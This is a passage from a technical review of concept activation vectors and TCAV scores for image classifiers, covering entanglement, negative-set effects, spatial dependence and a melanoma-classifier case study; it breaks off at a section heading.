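The clearest demonstration comes from *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which kept a skin-cancer classifier fixed and changed only the images used to examine it. CAVs gave substantial importance to an artificial microscope border that the network had never seen in training, when the border was more common in the melanoma pictures used for the test. The paper's own method splits a layer's variation among all concepts jointly.

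### What the negative set contributes

The cosine similarity between two concept vectors also depends on what the analyst subtracted to get them. Suppose a network represents red and green separately, so that the mean activations for red and green pictures, $m_1$ and $m_2$, are at right angles and equally long. The analyst subtracts the mean activation for ordinary photographs, $n$, which has the same length and is at right angles to both. The resulting vectors, $m_1 - n$ and $m_2 - n$, have a dot product of $n \cdot n$, since all other terms are zero, and each has a squared length of twice that. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0.5. Red and green have nothing in common in this network, but both vectors contain $-n$, which points away from ordinary photographs.

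Now suppose that the negative images are a balanced mixture of $k$ colours, of which each object can have only one. The negative mean is the average $\bar m$ of the $k$ colour means. With each mean of length 1,

$$(m_1 - \bar m)\cdot(m_2 - \bar m) = -\frac{1}{k}, \qquad \lVert m_1 - \bar m \rVert^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \cos = -\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

The next table applies these illustrative calculations to the same imaginary network.

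| Negative set for each colour | Cosine of the "red" and "green" vectors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.5 |
| The same pictures with the colour taken out | 0 |
| A mixture of six colours | −0.2 |
| A mixture of three colours | −0.5 |
| The other colour | −1 |

The last row is true of pattern vectors in any network, because red minus green is the exact opposite of green minus red.

Nicolson and colleagues found negative similarities between the vectors for mutually exclusive concepts in Elements, such as red, green and blue. They think training favours opposed directions for concepts that can't occur together, so the network itself encodes the fact that a red object isn't green or blue. The negative similarities were weaker in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, than in the simple version, which has three. They attribute this to the larger number of concepts in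 each group.

The calculation gives the same pattern even if the network does no such reasoning. The negative images in Elements contain a mixture of all colours, so the expected similarity weakens from −0.5 to −0.2 when the number of colours rises from three to six. A negative similarity therefore isn't evidence against the network keeping its colours at right angles, though the calculation doesn't show that it does. Pairs of images that differ only in whether an object has colour would be a better test.

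Nicolson and colleagues are right, though, that the "red" vector means "red, not green and not blue". With three colours, it is proportional to $(2, -1, -1)$. If a class output depends only on green, with the gradient $(0, 1, 0)$, its derivative along this vector is −1, so the TCAV score for "red" is 0. An analyst would conclude that red counts against the class, even though the output doesn't depend on red.

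Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs rarely divide so neatly into a few exclusive groups. The opposite effect, in which sharing the same negatives makes vectors more alike, may explain why they got similar vectors for regular and irregular versions of the same skin feature. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) call the choice of non-concept images "rather arbitrary" and warn that a CAV can depend strongly on it.

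### When the classifier does the mixing

A vector taken from classifier weights can carry other concepts even when the probe images are balanced. Pahde and colleagues include other concepts' signals among the distractors that a linear classifier learns to cancel. Suppose a layer has two activations, and red adds $(1, 0)$ while a triangle adds $(0.5, 1)$. The first activation then responds partly to triangles. If triangles are equally common in the positive and negative sets for "red", the pattern vector is $(1, 0)$. But if there is little other noise, the best classifier subtracts half of the second activation to cancel the effect of triangles, so its weights are $(1, -0.5)$.

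| | Pattern vector $(1, 0)$ | Classifier weights $(1, -0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Response to red | 1 | 1 |
| Response to a triangle | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effect of adding the vector | Adds red | Adds 1.25 times red and removes half a triangle |
| Derivative when the gradient is $(0, 1)$ | 0 | −0.5 |

By the formal definition, the pattern vector is entangled because it responds to triangles. Yet it gives the right derivative for red, which is zero when a class output has the gradient $(0, 1)$, because that output depends only on the second activation and red doesn't change it. The classifier's vector doesn't respond to triangles, but a step along it removes some of the triangle concept, so red wrongly appears to lower the output.

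The definition of entanglement is based on what a vector detects, whereas TCAV uses the vector as a change to the activations. An analyst interpreting a TCAV score therefore needs to know what else the vector adds or removes, and passing the test for entanglement doesn't show this.

### How much is left for the network

Zhou and Gerych offer a rough way to separate the mixing that arises because concepts happen to appear together in the images from the mixing that arises because they overlap in the network. They took a network that represents images and captions in a common space, added a small trainable part that reduces each image to 256 numbers, and had a language model label all the images for 256 concepts. They first computed the difference of means for each concept. They then used a regression that predicts the activations from all 256 labels at once, so that each concept's vector reflects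 only what the other labels don't account for. In the example with 80% and 30%, such a regression would return $d_1$.

They summarise overlap as the root-mean-square cosine similarity over all pairs of concepts. They also add up the concept scores for ten attributes of a picture and check whether the right picture ranks in the top five of 278.

| Concept directions | Overlap | Right picture in the top five |
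|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Joint regression, then made exactly perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| Joint regression, with the added part trained to separate them | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Controlling for the other concepts removes a good part of the overlap, but what remains is well above the overlap of about 0.063 between random directions in 256 dimensions. Some of the remainder must come from the network itself or from concepts missing from the labels, since the regression can control only for labelled concepts. The labels also contain any mistakes the language model made.

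A low cosine between two concept vectors can mean that the network represents the concepts separately, or only that the vectors were made perpendicular afterwards, which doesn't separate concepts the network has mixed. In the retrieval results, making the vectors perpendicular reduces the overlap to zero but gives only about half the improvement that comes from changing the activations.

### Training the vectors to be perpendicular

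Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network as it is and fit the vectors of all concepts together. They start from pattern vectors and add a penalty for any pair that is not at right angles. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the concept vectors, each with length 1, then $CC^\top$ is the matrix of their cosine similarities. The training loss is

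$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ measures how well the vectors fit the concept labels, $I$ is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 contribute $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ to the penalty. A cosine of −0.5 costs the same, so the method also pulls exclusive concepts back towards a right angle. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the angles matter compared with the fit. In a variant of the method, an analyst can choose pairs whose penalty counts more or less than the rest.

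Erogullari and colleagues tested this on the 40 attributes of CelebA and on computer-generated birds, where 70% of the birds with a given beak had a particular tail. In both VGG16 and ResNet18, 300 rounds of training made the vectors perpendicular or nearly so. They also measured how well each vector detects its concept, using AUROC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Average AUROC rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting value. But the change varied by concept. In VGG16, AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and barely changed for "black hair". I suspect it fell for "young" because the original vector had detected that concept largely through other attributes, such as grey hair.

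Values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular vectors that detected their concepts slightly better than separately fitted ones. Detection dropped sharply at much larger values, because training then optimizes only the angles between the vectors and may produce almost any perpendicular set.

Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for whether a vector points in the right direction. This is a weak check, because classifier weights can detect a concept better than a pattern vector does and still point further from the true direction. Tests that use the vectors to change something are more informative.

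In one of these, Erogullari and colleagues added two versions of the "necktie" vector to an image generator's internal representation of a face. The ordinary vector added a moustache and glasses along with the necktie, while the perpendicular vector added the necktie with much less of the other two. They show this on example faces but don't measure the difference.

The other test removes a shortcut that a network has learned. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a VGG16 network would learn to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. They also put a white box in 50% of the timestamped pictures and 10% of the rest. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations made the network only slightly more accurate when every test picture had a timestamp, and clearly less accurate on clean pictures. When they removed the perpendicular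 vector instead, the network did well on both.

The earlier formula suggests why. The ordinary vector contains the box with a weight of $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, but blond hair is probably the larger problem. If 15% of the people are blond, 93% of the timestamped pictures show blond people, compared with 10% of the others. The vector therefore also contains "blond hair" with a weight of about 0.8, so removing the vector deletes much of what the network needs for its task.

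### Whether related concepts should be forced apart

Making the vectors perpendicular corrects them only if the network's own concept directions are perpendicular and the method turns only the vectors that are wrong. If the first concept's vector is $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$, as before, and the second's is equally contaminated, $d_2 + 0.5\,d_1$, the nearest perpendicular pair is exactly $d_1$ and $d_2$. But if the analyst chose the second probe set well and its vector is already $d_2$, the nearest perpendicular pair turns both vectors by 13 degrees. The first vector then still contains some of the second concept, and its derivative for the gradient $(-0.2, 1)$ is still positive, while the second vector, which was correct, is now wrong. The penalty of Erogullari and colleagues may divide the turn differently, but it contains no information about which vector is wrong.

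*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) considers a network that has to recognise concepts in any combination, including new ones. In such a network, changing one concept must leave the linear readout of every other concept unchanged. Under the paper's assumptions, the change caused by a concept lies along that concept's own readout direction, so the directions have to be perpendicular. This doesn't imply that a given network meets the requirement, and training only on red triangles wouldn't push a network to meet it. The argument also applies only to concepts that can vary independently, which "red" and "green" can't do on the same object.

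Vectors for related concepts can also overlap and still be distinguishable. *From Stories to Features* (2026) studies 1,036 concept vectors in language models. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth (versus coldness) had a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy (versus indifference), while its median cosine with the other concepts was 0.163. Estimation error still wouldn't explain the gap between even the closest vectors, because every concept in the three models tested was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise away from its nearest neighbour. Warmth and empathy have a lot in common, and making their vectors perpendicular would remove what they share from at least one of them.

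A right angle between two vectors doesn't prove that their concepts are independent, either. Gangloff tried estimating vectors after rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in all directions. The vectors for a mathematical concept and a broader concept that contains it were then nearly perpendicular, almost exactly like those for two unrelated concepts, even though the concepts are related by definition (every group is a monoid, for example).

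Separating the directions also makes them worse at detecting concepts. In Zhou and Gerych's experiments, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.907 for recognising concepts in new pictures, against 0.868 for the separated directions. Correlated concepts help predict whether a concept is present, and a vector that ignores them loses that information.

Whether to separate the vectors of overlapping concepts depends on what the vectors are for. Someone who wants to add a necktie without a moustache, or delete a timestamp without deleting blond hair, has good reason to separate them and can check the result by looking at what changes in the image. The case is weaker for TCAV, which is meant to show what the network does with a concept, because a vector trained with a penalty on its angles to other vectors may no longer match anything in the network. I would first make the other concepts equally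 common in the positive and negative images, which removes accidental overlap without assuming anything about the network. If pairs such as "necktie" and "moustache" remain similar after that, an analyst can use the weighted version of the penalty to separate them while leaving "field" and "grass" mostly unchanged.

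## How a vector depends on where the concept appears in the image

A probe set can link a concept to a position in the image, just as it can link one concept to another. If the stripes in most positive images are on the left, the fitted vector may represent "stripes on the left" and barely respond to stripes on the right. Nicolson and colleagues call this spatial dependence and define it separately for a layer's activations and for a vector.

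### Definitions for activations and for vectors

A layer has a spatially dependent representation of a concept if its activations reveal where the concept is. Formally, some function $\phi$ turns the activations $a$ of an image into the concept's location $\mu$:

$$\phi(a) = \mu \quad \text{for every image that shows the concept.}$$

The location can be as coarse as "left" or "right", or as fine as a map of the pixels that show the concept.

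A vector $v$ is spatially dependent with respect to two locations if it responds more strongly to the concept at one of them. Write $a_1$ for the activations of an image with the concept at the first location and $a_2$ for those of an image with the concept at the second. The condition is

$$a_1 \cdot v > a_2 \cdot v \quad \text{for every such pair of images.}$$

If a vector scores every image with the concept on the left higher than every image with it on the right, some threshold on the score separates the two groups, so the layer's activations must reveal which side the concept is on. But a layer can keep full information about location even when a vector fitted there gives both sides the same score.

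A single exception is enough to violate this definition, as with the definition of entanglement, so Nicolson and colleagues compare distributions of dot products. In a network trained on Elements, images with stripes on the left and images with stripes on the right formed separate distributions. This was true for both the vector fitted to stripes on the left and the one fitted to stripes on the right.

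### An example with two positions

For example, a layer might have a single channel, a stripe detector, at two positions. An image with stripes on the left has the activations $(1, 0)$, one with stripes on the right has $(0, 1)$, and one without stripes has $(0, 0)$. The detector works equally well on both sides, but the activations still encode where the stripes are because each side has its own coordinate.

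Suppose all the positive images have their stripes on the left. The difference of means and a support vector machine then both give a vector in the direction $(1, 0)$. Stripes on the right score 0 along this vector, the same as no stripes.

If 80% of the positive images have stripes on the left and the rest have them on the right, the difference of means is $(0.8, 0.2)$. Each entry is the fraction of positive images in the probe set with stripes at that position. With an even split, the vector is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which weights both positions equally.

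### Averaging over positions

An analyst who can't balance the locations can average each channel over all positions before fitting the vector. Both striped images then become the single number 0.5 and the image without stripes becomes 0, so the location no longer affects the fit. For channel weights $w$ and $P$ positions with activations $a_1, \dots, a_P$,

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} a_p\Big) = \sum_{p} \frac{w}{P} \cdot a_p .$$

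A vector fitted to the averages is therefore equivalent to a full-length vector that repeats the same channel weights at every position. For the block of 100,352 activations described earlier, the analyst estimates only 512 weights, one per channel. For pattern vectors, averaging a finished vector over positions gives the same weights as averaging the activations before fitting.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) averages a difference of means in this way to find which channels a concept activates, wherever it appears. To find the concept in a new image, it multiplies the activations at each position by these channel weights and adds up the results for that position. In the example above, an image with stripes on the left gives the map $(1, 0)$. The location comes from the image's activations, since the vector doesn't contain it. Elisha and colleagues build their maps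 for convolutional networks in nearly the same way.

Delzer and Bender average each channel or take its maximum, and suggest that either may reduce noise and save memory. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, names two earlier methods that averaged to save memory. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a type of model that classifies an image from a list of concept scores, which it computes from activations the network has already averaged.

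Averaging across positions dilutes small concepts. A beak that fills one of 196 positions changes the average by only 1/196 of its effect at that position. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but the maximum is not a linear function of the activations, so the resulting vector has no full-length equivalent.

The larger problem is that an averaged vector can't represent "stripes on the left", even when the network's output depends on which side the stripes are on. The table gives the directional derivatives for four possible gradients of a class output in the two-position layer.

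| Gradient | Left vector $(1, 0)$ | Right vector $(0, 1)$ | Averaged vector $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1, 0.1)$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(1, -2)$ | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

In the last row, stripes on the left raise the output and stripes on the right lower it. The averaged vector gives only the net effect, so an analyst using it would conclude that stripes count against the class.

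### Location that survives averaging

Averaging removes a bias toward one side of the image only if the same channels respond on both sides. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, found that different sides often activate different channels. They placed each small picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the cell from its averaged channels alone. The network was right 100% of the time, even on a 7 by 7 grid.

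Randomly shuffling the averaged channels before the final layer reduced accuracy on that grid to 21%. A network trained to name the object in the picture lost much less accuracy from shuffling, falling from 82% to 70%. So the pattern of active channels in the first network encoded location.

Islam and colleagues trained those networks to predict locations, which most classifiers aren't trained to do. But they could also read the location from a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights. They applied the same channel weights at every position and then averaged the results, which is the same as applying a linear classifier to the averaged activations. A CAV fitted to averaged activations is also a linear classifier, so it can pick up location too.

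Suppose one channel detects stripes anywhere and another detects them only near the left edge. After averaging over positions and rescaling, stripes on the left give $(1, 1)$ and stripes on the right give $(1, 0)$. A vector fitted to left-hand stripes is $(1, 1)$, and its dot product is 2 with stripes on the left and 1 with stripes on the right. Averaging has reduced the vector's dependence on position but not removed it, so varying where the stripes appear in the probe set would still help.

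### Drawing a vector as a heat map

To see whether a full-length vector prefers some positions, Nicolson and colleagues draw a heat map of its spatial norms. With the vector's entries arranged by height, width and channel again, the norm at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{ijd}^{\,2}} .$$

For a vector of length 1, the squared norms at all positions add up to 1, so a vector spread evenly over 14 by 14 positions has a norm of $1/14 \approx 0.07$ at each one.

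The mean of the entries at each position would be a simpler measure, but it can miss a strong effect. For example, if a vector has the entries $(3, -3)$ at some position and the gradient there is $(2, -2)$, that position adds $6 + 6 = 12$ to the directional derivative, although the vector's entries there have a mean of zero. Their norm is about 4.2. Nicolson and colleagues use the mean only as a supplement, to show the direction of an effect.

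A position's contribution to the directional derivative can't exceed its spatial norm times the length of the gradient there. A region with a norm near zero therefore has almost no influence on the TCAV score. A region with a large norm can also have little influence, because the gradient there may be small or nearly perpendicular to the vector.

A vector can still depend on position when its map of norms is even. For example, a vector with entries $(1, 0)$ on the left and $(0, 1)$ on the right has the same norm on both sides, but it responds to the first channel on the left and the second on the right.

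Nicolson and colleagues drew these maps for deliberately biased probe sets. In Elements they could place objects wherever they wanted, so they made one set of images with red objects only on the left and another with red objects only on the right. They couldn't do this with ImageNet's photographs, so they greyed out the middle of striped images to get "striped edges" and the edges to get "striped middle".

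The maps roughly matched where the concept appeared in the probe images. The "red left" vectors had high norms on the left, and the "red right" vectors had high norms on the right. One kind of "striped" vector was strongest at the edges and the other in the middle. Ordinary probe sets for "red" and "striped" gave nearly even maps. These results reject the null hypothesis that a CAV can't depend on location. The network stayed the same throughout, so the bias can come from the probe images alone.

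Spatial norms describe the vector at one layer, whereas *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) maps a vector's effect onto the pixels. It studies a vector for the change from a handwritten 8 to a 0. For each 8, the method searches for the small change in the pixels that moves the activations furthest along the vector. These changes were concentrated in the centre. The vector depends on location here because the concept does, since removing the middle stroke of an 8 leaves a 0.

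### One vector at a time

Nicolson and colleagues produced the even map for "striped" in ImageNet by averaging over vectors fitted with different random negative sets (30 sets by default). They also drew maps for individual vectors in a late block of ResNet-50. These maps were all uneven, and their patterns differed between negative sets even though the positive images were always the same.

The way a support vector machine computes its vector may explain this. The vector is a weighted sum of the activations of individual probe images, with positive weights for images of the concept and negative weights for the others. Images near the boundary get most of the weight. If one of these is a random photograph with a fence in the lower left corner, the fence changes the vector at those positions. A different negative set changes the vector at other positions, and these effects even out over many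 fits.

The standard TCAV procedure averages scores over many vectors, so these accidental position biases should mostly cancel. They remain when someone uses a single vector to sort photographs by how striped they are, explain one prediction, or remove a shortcut, such as a watermark, from the activations. The vector would rank two equally striped photographs differently because of where the stripes are, and removing a watermark could work better in one corner than in another.

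Anyone who relies on one vector should draw that vector's own map, because an average of 30 maps hides the problem. If the map is uneven for no good reason, averaging the 30 vectors or fitting one vector with many more negative images should make it more even. Averaging over positions removes the unevenness, but it also removes any information about location that the analyst wanted to keep.

### Testing whether a network treats a concept alike everywhere

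Nicolson and colleagues also use spatial dependence to test a network, by comparing the TCAV scores of a left vector and a right vector for the same class. If the scores differ, the network is not translation invariant for that concept and class, meaning that moving the concept changes its effect on the output. The scores can differ only if the activations contain information about the concept's location and the class output responds differently to different positions.

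They tried this on a version of Elements with extra classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the scores for "stripes", "triangle", "stripes left" and "triangle left" were all high, while the scores for "stripes right" and "triangle right" were often not significantly different from the null. This is correct, since an accurate network has to ignore striped triangles on the right for this class.

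The high score for plain "stripes" can mislead, because an analyst who fitted only that ordinary vector would conclude that stripes help without learning that they help on only one side of the image.

Nicolson and colleagues compared ResNet-50 concept vectors for the edges and the middle of the image. They give two example ImageNet classes, one of them "anemone fish", for which at least one concept scored above the null with one vector and below it with the other. The higher score suggests that the concept raises the class output, and the lower score that it reduces it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

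Equal scores are weaker evidence than different ones. If the gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, as in the second row of the earlier table, stripes on the left have ten times the effect of stripes on the right, but both TCAV scores are 1 because both derivatives are positive. Comparing the average size of the derivatives would show the difference.

A significant score on the left and an insignificant one on the right, or the reverse, also don't show that the two differ, because nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Testing the difference between left and right directly is better. The negative images also need the same restriction as the positive ones. If the positives leave the right half empty and the negatives don't, the vector for "stripes on the left" will also represent "nothing on the right".

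### What happens just before the output

The comparison can't detect a preference for one side in a layer followed only by average pooling and a linear output. As in the earlier proof for layers with only linear steps after them, the gradient is the same for every image. Average pooling also makes it the same at every position, namely $w_k / P$, where $w_k$ stands for the output's channel weights for class $k$. If $v_p$ is the part of a concept vector that belongs to position $p$, the directional derivative is

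$$\sum_p \frac{w_k}{P} \cdot v_p = w_k \cdot \bar v , \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p v_p .$$

Only the vector's average over positions matters. A left vector and a right vector that use the same channels, but at different positions, have the same average and therefore the same derivative for every image. Both score 0 or both score 1. $\blacksquare$

The scores can still differ if the two vectors use different channels. The network for Elements ends in this way, and it has to distinguish striped triangles on the left from those on the right. It can do so only if its earlier layers turn location into differences between channels, as Islam and colleagues found. The comparison is therefore more useful in earlier layers, where the positions of the activations may still encode location and the rest of the network can respond to it.

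### Convolutional networks can learn to ignore location

A convolution is equivariant, meaning that its output moves when the object moves, whereas an invariant layer would give the same output wherever the object was. Many researchers have assumed that convolutional networks are invariant because the same detectors run at every position, a mistake that Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, attribute to confusing the two properties. Even equivariance is imperfect in practice, because most networks skip positions as they shrink the image from layer to layer.

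Biscione and Bowers trained networks on small objects that always appeared at the left of a large black canvas, then tested them on the same objects elsewhere on the canvas. VGG16 and AlexNet performed at chance when trained from random weights. Of the seven networks tested, only DenseNet-121 was consistently accurate for most sets of objects. Adding an average pooling layer to VGG16 raised its accuracy to 98%, but ResNet-50 failed even though it already has such a layer. ResNet-50's errors formed a checkerboard pattern, which may come from the skipped positions.

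All seven networks did better if they had first trained on ImageNet, even though the new objects looked nothing like its photographs. Biscione and Bowers suspected this was because ImageNet training crops each photograph at random, which changes where objects appear in the image. To test this, they trained networks on simple objects placed all over the canvas. Many of these networks then recognised new objects in places where those objects had not appeared during training, though training on very simple objects didn't help with more complex ones.

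A network can also lose translation invariance. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on 3D objects in all positions until they were at least 95% accurate, then trained them further with the same objects in one position. Their accuracy across all positions fell to about 80%. A result about translation invariance may therefore no longer hold after someone adapts the network to a new dataset, as researchers commonly do for medical images.

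ImageNet training doesn't make networks fully invariant either. Islam and colleagues moved photographs by up to 8 pixels and found that a standard ResNet-18 gave the same answer 89.5% of the time. Some tasks also need location. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they identified the channels that changed most when they mirrored the image. Removing 500 of these, out of 2,048, reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions from 74.0% to 64.7%, while removing 500 random channels reduced it to 70.5%.

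### Vision transformers

Nicolson and colleagues repeated the left and right comparison on a vision transformer after fine-tuning it on the Elements classes that depend on location. The left and right scores differed again, but much less than in ResNet-50. They call this result preliminary. They couldn't use spatial norms to check the vectors because, although each image patch has its own activations in a transformer, attention mixes information between patches, so a patch's activations may not describe that part of the image.

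Such a network can still contain information about location, despite the weaker effect. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, studied the two common ways of supplying this information. Older models, including the type that Nicolson and colleagues tested, add a learned position vector to each patch at the start. In four such models, Mannes and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find about 20 directions that respond to particular rows or columns. A linear classifier could identify which of 196 positions a patch occupied with 99.7% accuracy in one of these models when it was unmodified.

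The networks also use this position information to classify photographs. Mannes and colleagues moved the position signals between patches of the same image, which left the pixels unchanged but scrambled the encoded positions. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than exchanging signals with the same patch of another image, which had little effect.

Newer models use rotary encoding, which changes how attention compares patches in every block rather than adding anything to the patches themselves. Location is harder to read from these models' activations, at least in early blocks. In the fifth of 12 blocks, linear classifiers identified the row and column of border patches with 95% to 100% accuracy, but only 14% to 56% for interior patches. When Mannes and colleagues turned the rotations off in the first six blocks, later blocks rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial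 structure. Removing location at one layer of such a model may therefore have little effect in later layers.

These results affect which patches one should average. If a layer stores location as a vector added to each patch, averaging over all patches adds the same constant to every image, which cancels between the positive and negative sets. Elisha and colleagues, however, average only the patches that show the concept. If beaks tend to be higher in the picture than the other parts that serve as negatives, the average position signals won't cancel, and the "beak" vector will partly encode "upper half of the image". Choosing negative patches from the same positions as the positive ones would prevent this.

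Other researchers have changed the networks to make them less dependent on location. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found in *What DINO saw* that position encodings bias the features of the widely used DINO transformers, which leads to poor results when dividing unfamiliar kinds of image into regions. They replaced the encodings with ones based on the distance between patches and trained the models to reproduce their original features. The new features were more uniform across the image and produced better regions. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a transformer designed to ignore shifts. It gives the same answer about 99% of the time when an image moves by a fraction of a pixel and wraps around at the edges.

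### A fault in the vector or a fact about the network

The probe images alone can skew a vector toward one side of the image, so the skew is not evidence that the network's predictions depend on location. If an analyst labels the vector "red" and means red anywhere in the image, the skew is a fault, and balanced probe images or averaging will usually fix most of it. If the concept includes a location, as "dark corners" does in skin images, the vector should represent that location too.

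The network determines whether a vector can favor one part of the image and whether this affects the output. If the left and right vectors detect their concepts equally well but their scores clearly differ, that is good evidence that the network treats the two sides differently. The best check is to move the concept in the input and see whether the class output changes as the scores predict. This is easy in Elements, and possible in photographs with objects that an analyst can paste in, such as a timestamp or a ruler.

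## The three checks applied to a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied their recommendations to a model trained to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs of skin. The concepts are features that dermatologists look for, such as an atypical pigment network (an uneven grid of dark lines that can be a sign of melanoma). These features are less clearly defined than stripes or triangles. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), which used CAVs on such photographs earlier, notes that even doctors often disagree about them.

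### The published method and the new set-up

The case study re-examines *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which used CAVs to correct a classifier. A network can learn to treat irrelevant details, such as a ruler next to the lesion or dark corners in the image, as evidence for or against cancer. Yan and colleagues fitted a vector for each medical concept and each irrelevant detail. They then replaced the network's last layers with a small model that receives only an image's score along each vector. A user can specify that this model should ignore rulers, and further training penalises any use of the "ruler" score. In one of their datasets, every melanoma in the training images had dark corners. Correcting the model to ignore dark corners raised its accuracy on melanomas in the test images from 23% to 85%.

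The method relies on each vector representing the concept it is labelled with. If the vector for "irregular pigmentation" also responds to dark corners, the model can still use the corners through that vector's score after the user has ruled them out.

Yan and colleagues' dataset isn't public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar test. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs, to separate melanomas from everything else. Its AUROC on validation images was 0.91. The concept images came from derm7pt, a set of 1,011 photographs in which experts labelled seven features from a melanoma checklist. Five of the features have a regular and an irregular form, which gives 12 medical concepts. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three possible confounders by hand: rulers, dark corners (from a round aperture) and dark borders (blacked-out rectangles).

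| | Yan and colleagues | Nicolson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the vectors | Changing how the model decides | TCAV scores |
| Layers | One | Several |
| Medical concepts | 12 | 12 |
| Possible confounders | 5 | 3 |
| Positive images per concept | 70 | 70 |
| Negative images | 70 per concept | 30 different sets per concept |

The case study tests whether vectors of the kind Yan and colleagues used would support an explanation. It can't overturn their results, because they never calculated TCAV scores.

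### How well the classifiers detect the concepts

Even before the three checks, the classifiers for the medical concepts were barely better than guessing when the negative images were random.

| Concepts | Negative images | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Random | 50–65% |
| Medical | Labelled "absent" for that feature | 60–75% |
| Possible confounders | Random | 80–90% |

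Random negatives limit the accuracy a classifier can reach, because some of them also show the concept. If 40% did, a perfect detector would reach only 80% accuracy on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to negatives that the experts had labelled "absent", which helped, but accuracies of 60 to 75% are still well below the 90% they required in their main experiments. Yan and colleagues had a similar gap, with accuracies of 62.5 to 77.5% for the medical concepts and 100% for all five confounders. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the confounders are easier because they are visually simple.

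### Medical scores that agree across layers

For many medical concepts, the scores agreed across layers with either kind of negative image. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, while scores for the confounders were often not significant. Nicolson and colleagues regard this as some evidence that the network judges lesions much as human experts do. An analyst who checked only significance and agreement between layers would probably have accepted the scores without further checks.

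That analyst should have been worried that the scores were about the same whether the classifiers were 50 to 65% or 60 to 75% accurate. A vector from a classifier close to guessing contains little information about the concept, so its score should be close to the null.

The shared positive images may explain why it isn't. For pictures of the usual size, a late layer of ResNet-50 has at least 100,000 activations, and a classifier with that many inputs can almost always separate 70 images from 70 others perfectly. Part of the vector then depends on chance features of those images. All 30 vectors for a concept use the same 70 positives, so they share this dependence, and their scores can agree with each other and differ significantly from the null. The vectors at different layers are trained on the same images too.

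Diagnosis may also affect the score. Irregular features are more common in melanomas, so the positive images for "irregular streaks" probably include more melanomas than the negatives. As with lipstick and women in CelebA, the score could then be high at every layer whether or not the network responds to streaks. An analyst could test this by choosing positive and negative images with the same share of melanomas.

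### Opposite concepts with similar vectors

Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposite findings, so Nicolson and colleagues expected their vectors to point in opposite directions, or at least to be less similar than other pairs. With "absent" negatives, the vector for regular vascular structures instead had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with the vectors for all other concepts. Other opposed pairs often showed the same pattern.

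Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the negative images, which the two concepts in a pair share. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, but this supports their explanation only weakly, because vectors from classifiers near 50% accuracy are so noisy that a real similarity could easily be lost.

They conclude that the vectors don't represent the concepts in their labels, and they decline to interpret the medical scores. A similarity of 0.11 is small, and some similarity is reasonable, since regular and irregular streaks are both streaks. But even this innocent explanation makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose that streaks of any kind change the average activations by $s$, and that irregularity adds $r$ while regularity subtracts it. With "absent" negatives, the differences of means are

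$$v_{\text{irregular}} = s + r, \qquad v_{\text{regular}} = s - r, \qquad v_{\text{irregular}} \cdot v_{\text{regular}} = \lVert s \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 .$$

The vectors are similar whenever the presence of streaks changes the activations more than their irregularity does. Suppose a step along $s$ raises the malignant output by 1 and a step along $r$ lowers it by 0.2. The derivative for "irregular streaks" is then $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and if this holds for every image, the TCAV score is 1. A doctor would wrongly conclude from that score that irregularity raises the malignant output, when it actually lowers it.

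If the regular images were used as negatives for the irregular ones, as Kim and colleagues suggested for related concepts, the vector would be $(s + r) - (s - r) = 2r$. It would contain only the irregularity, and its score would be 0.

### Dark borders at the top of the picture

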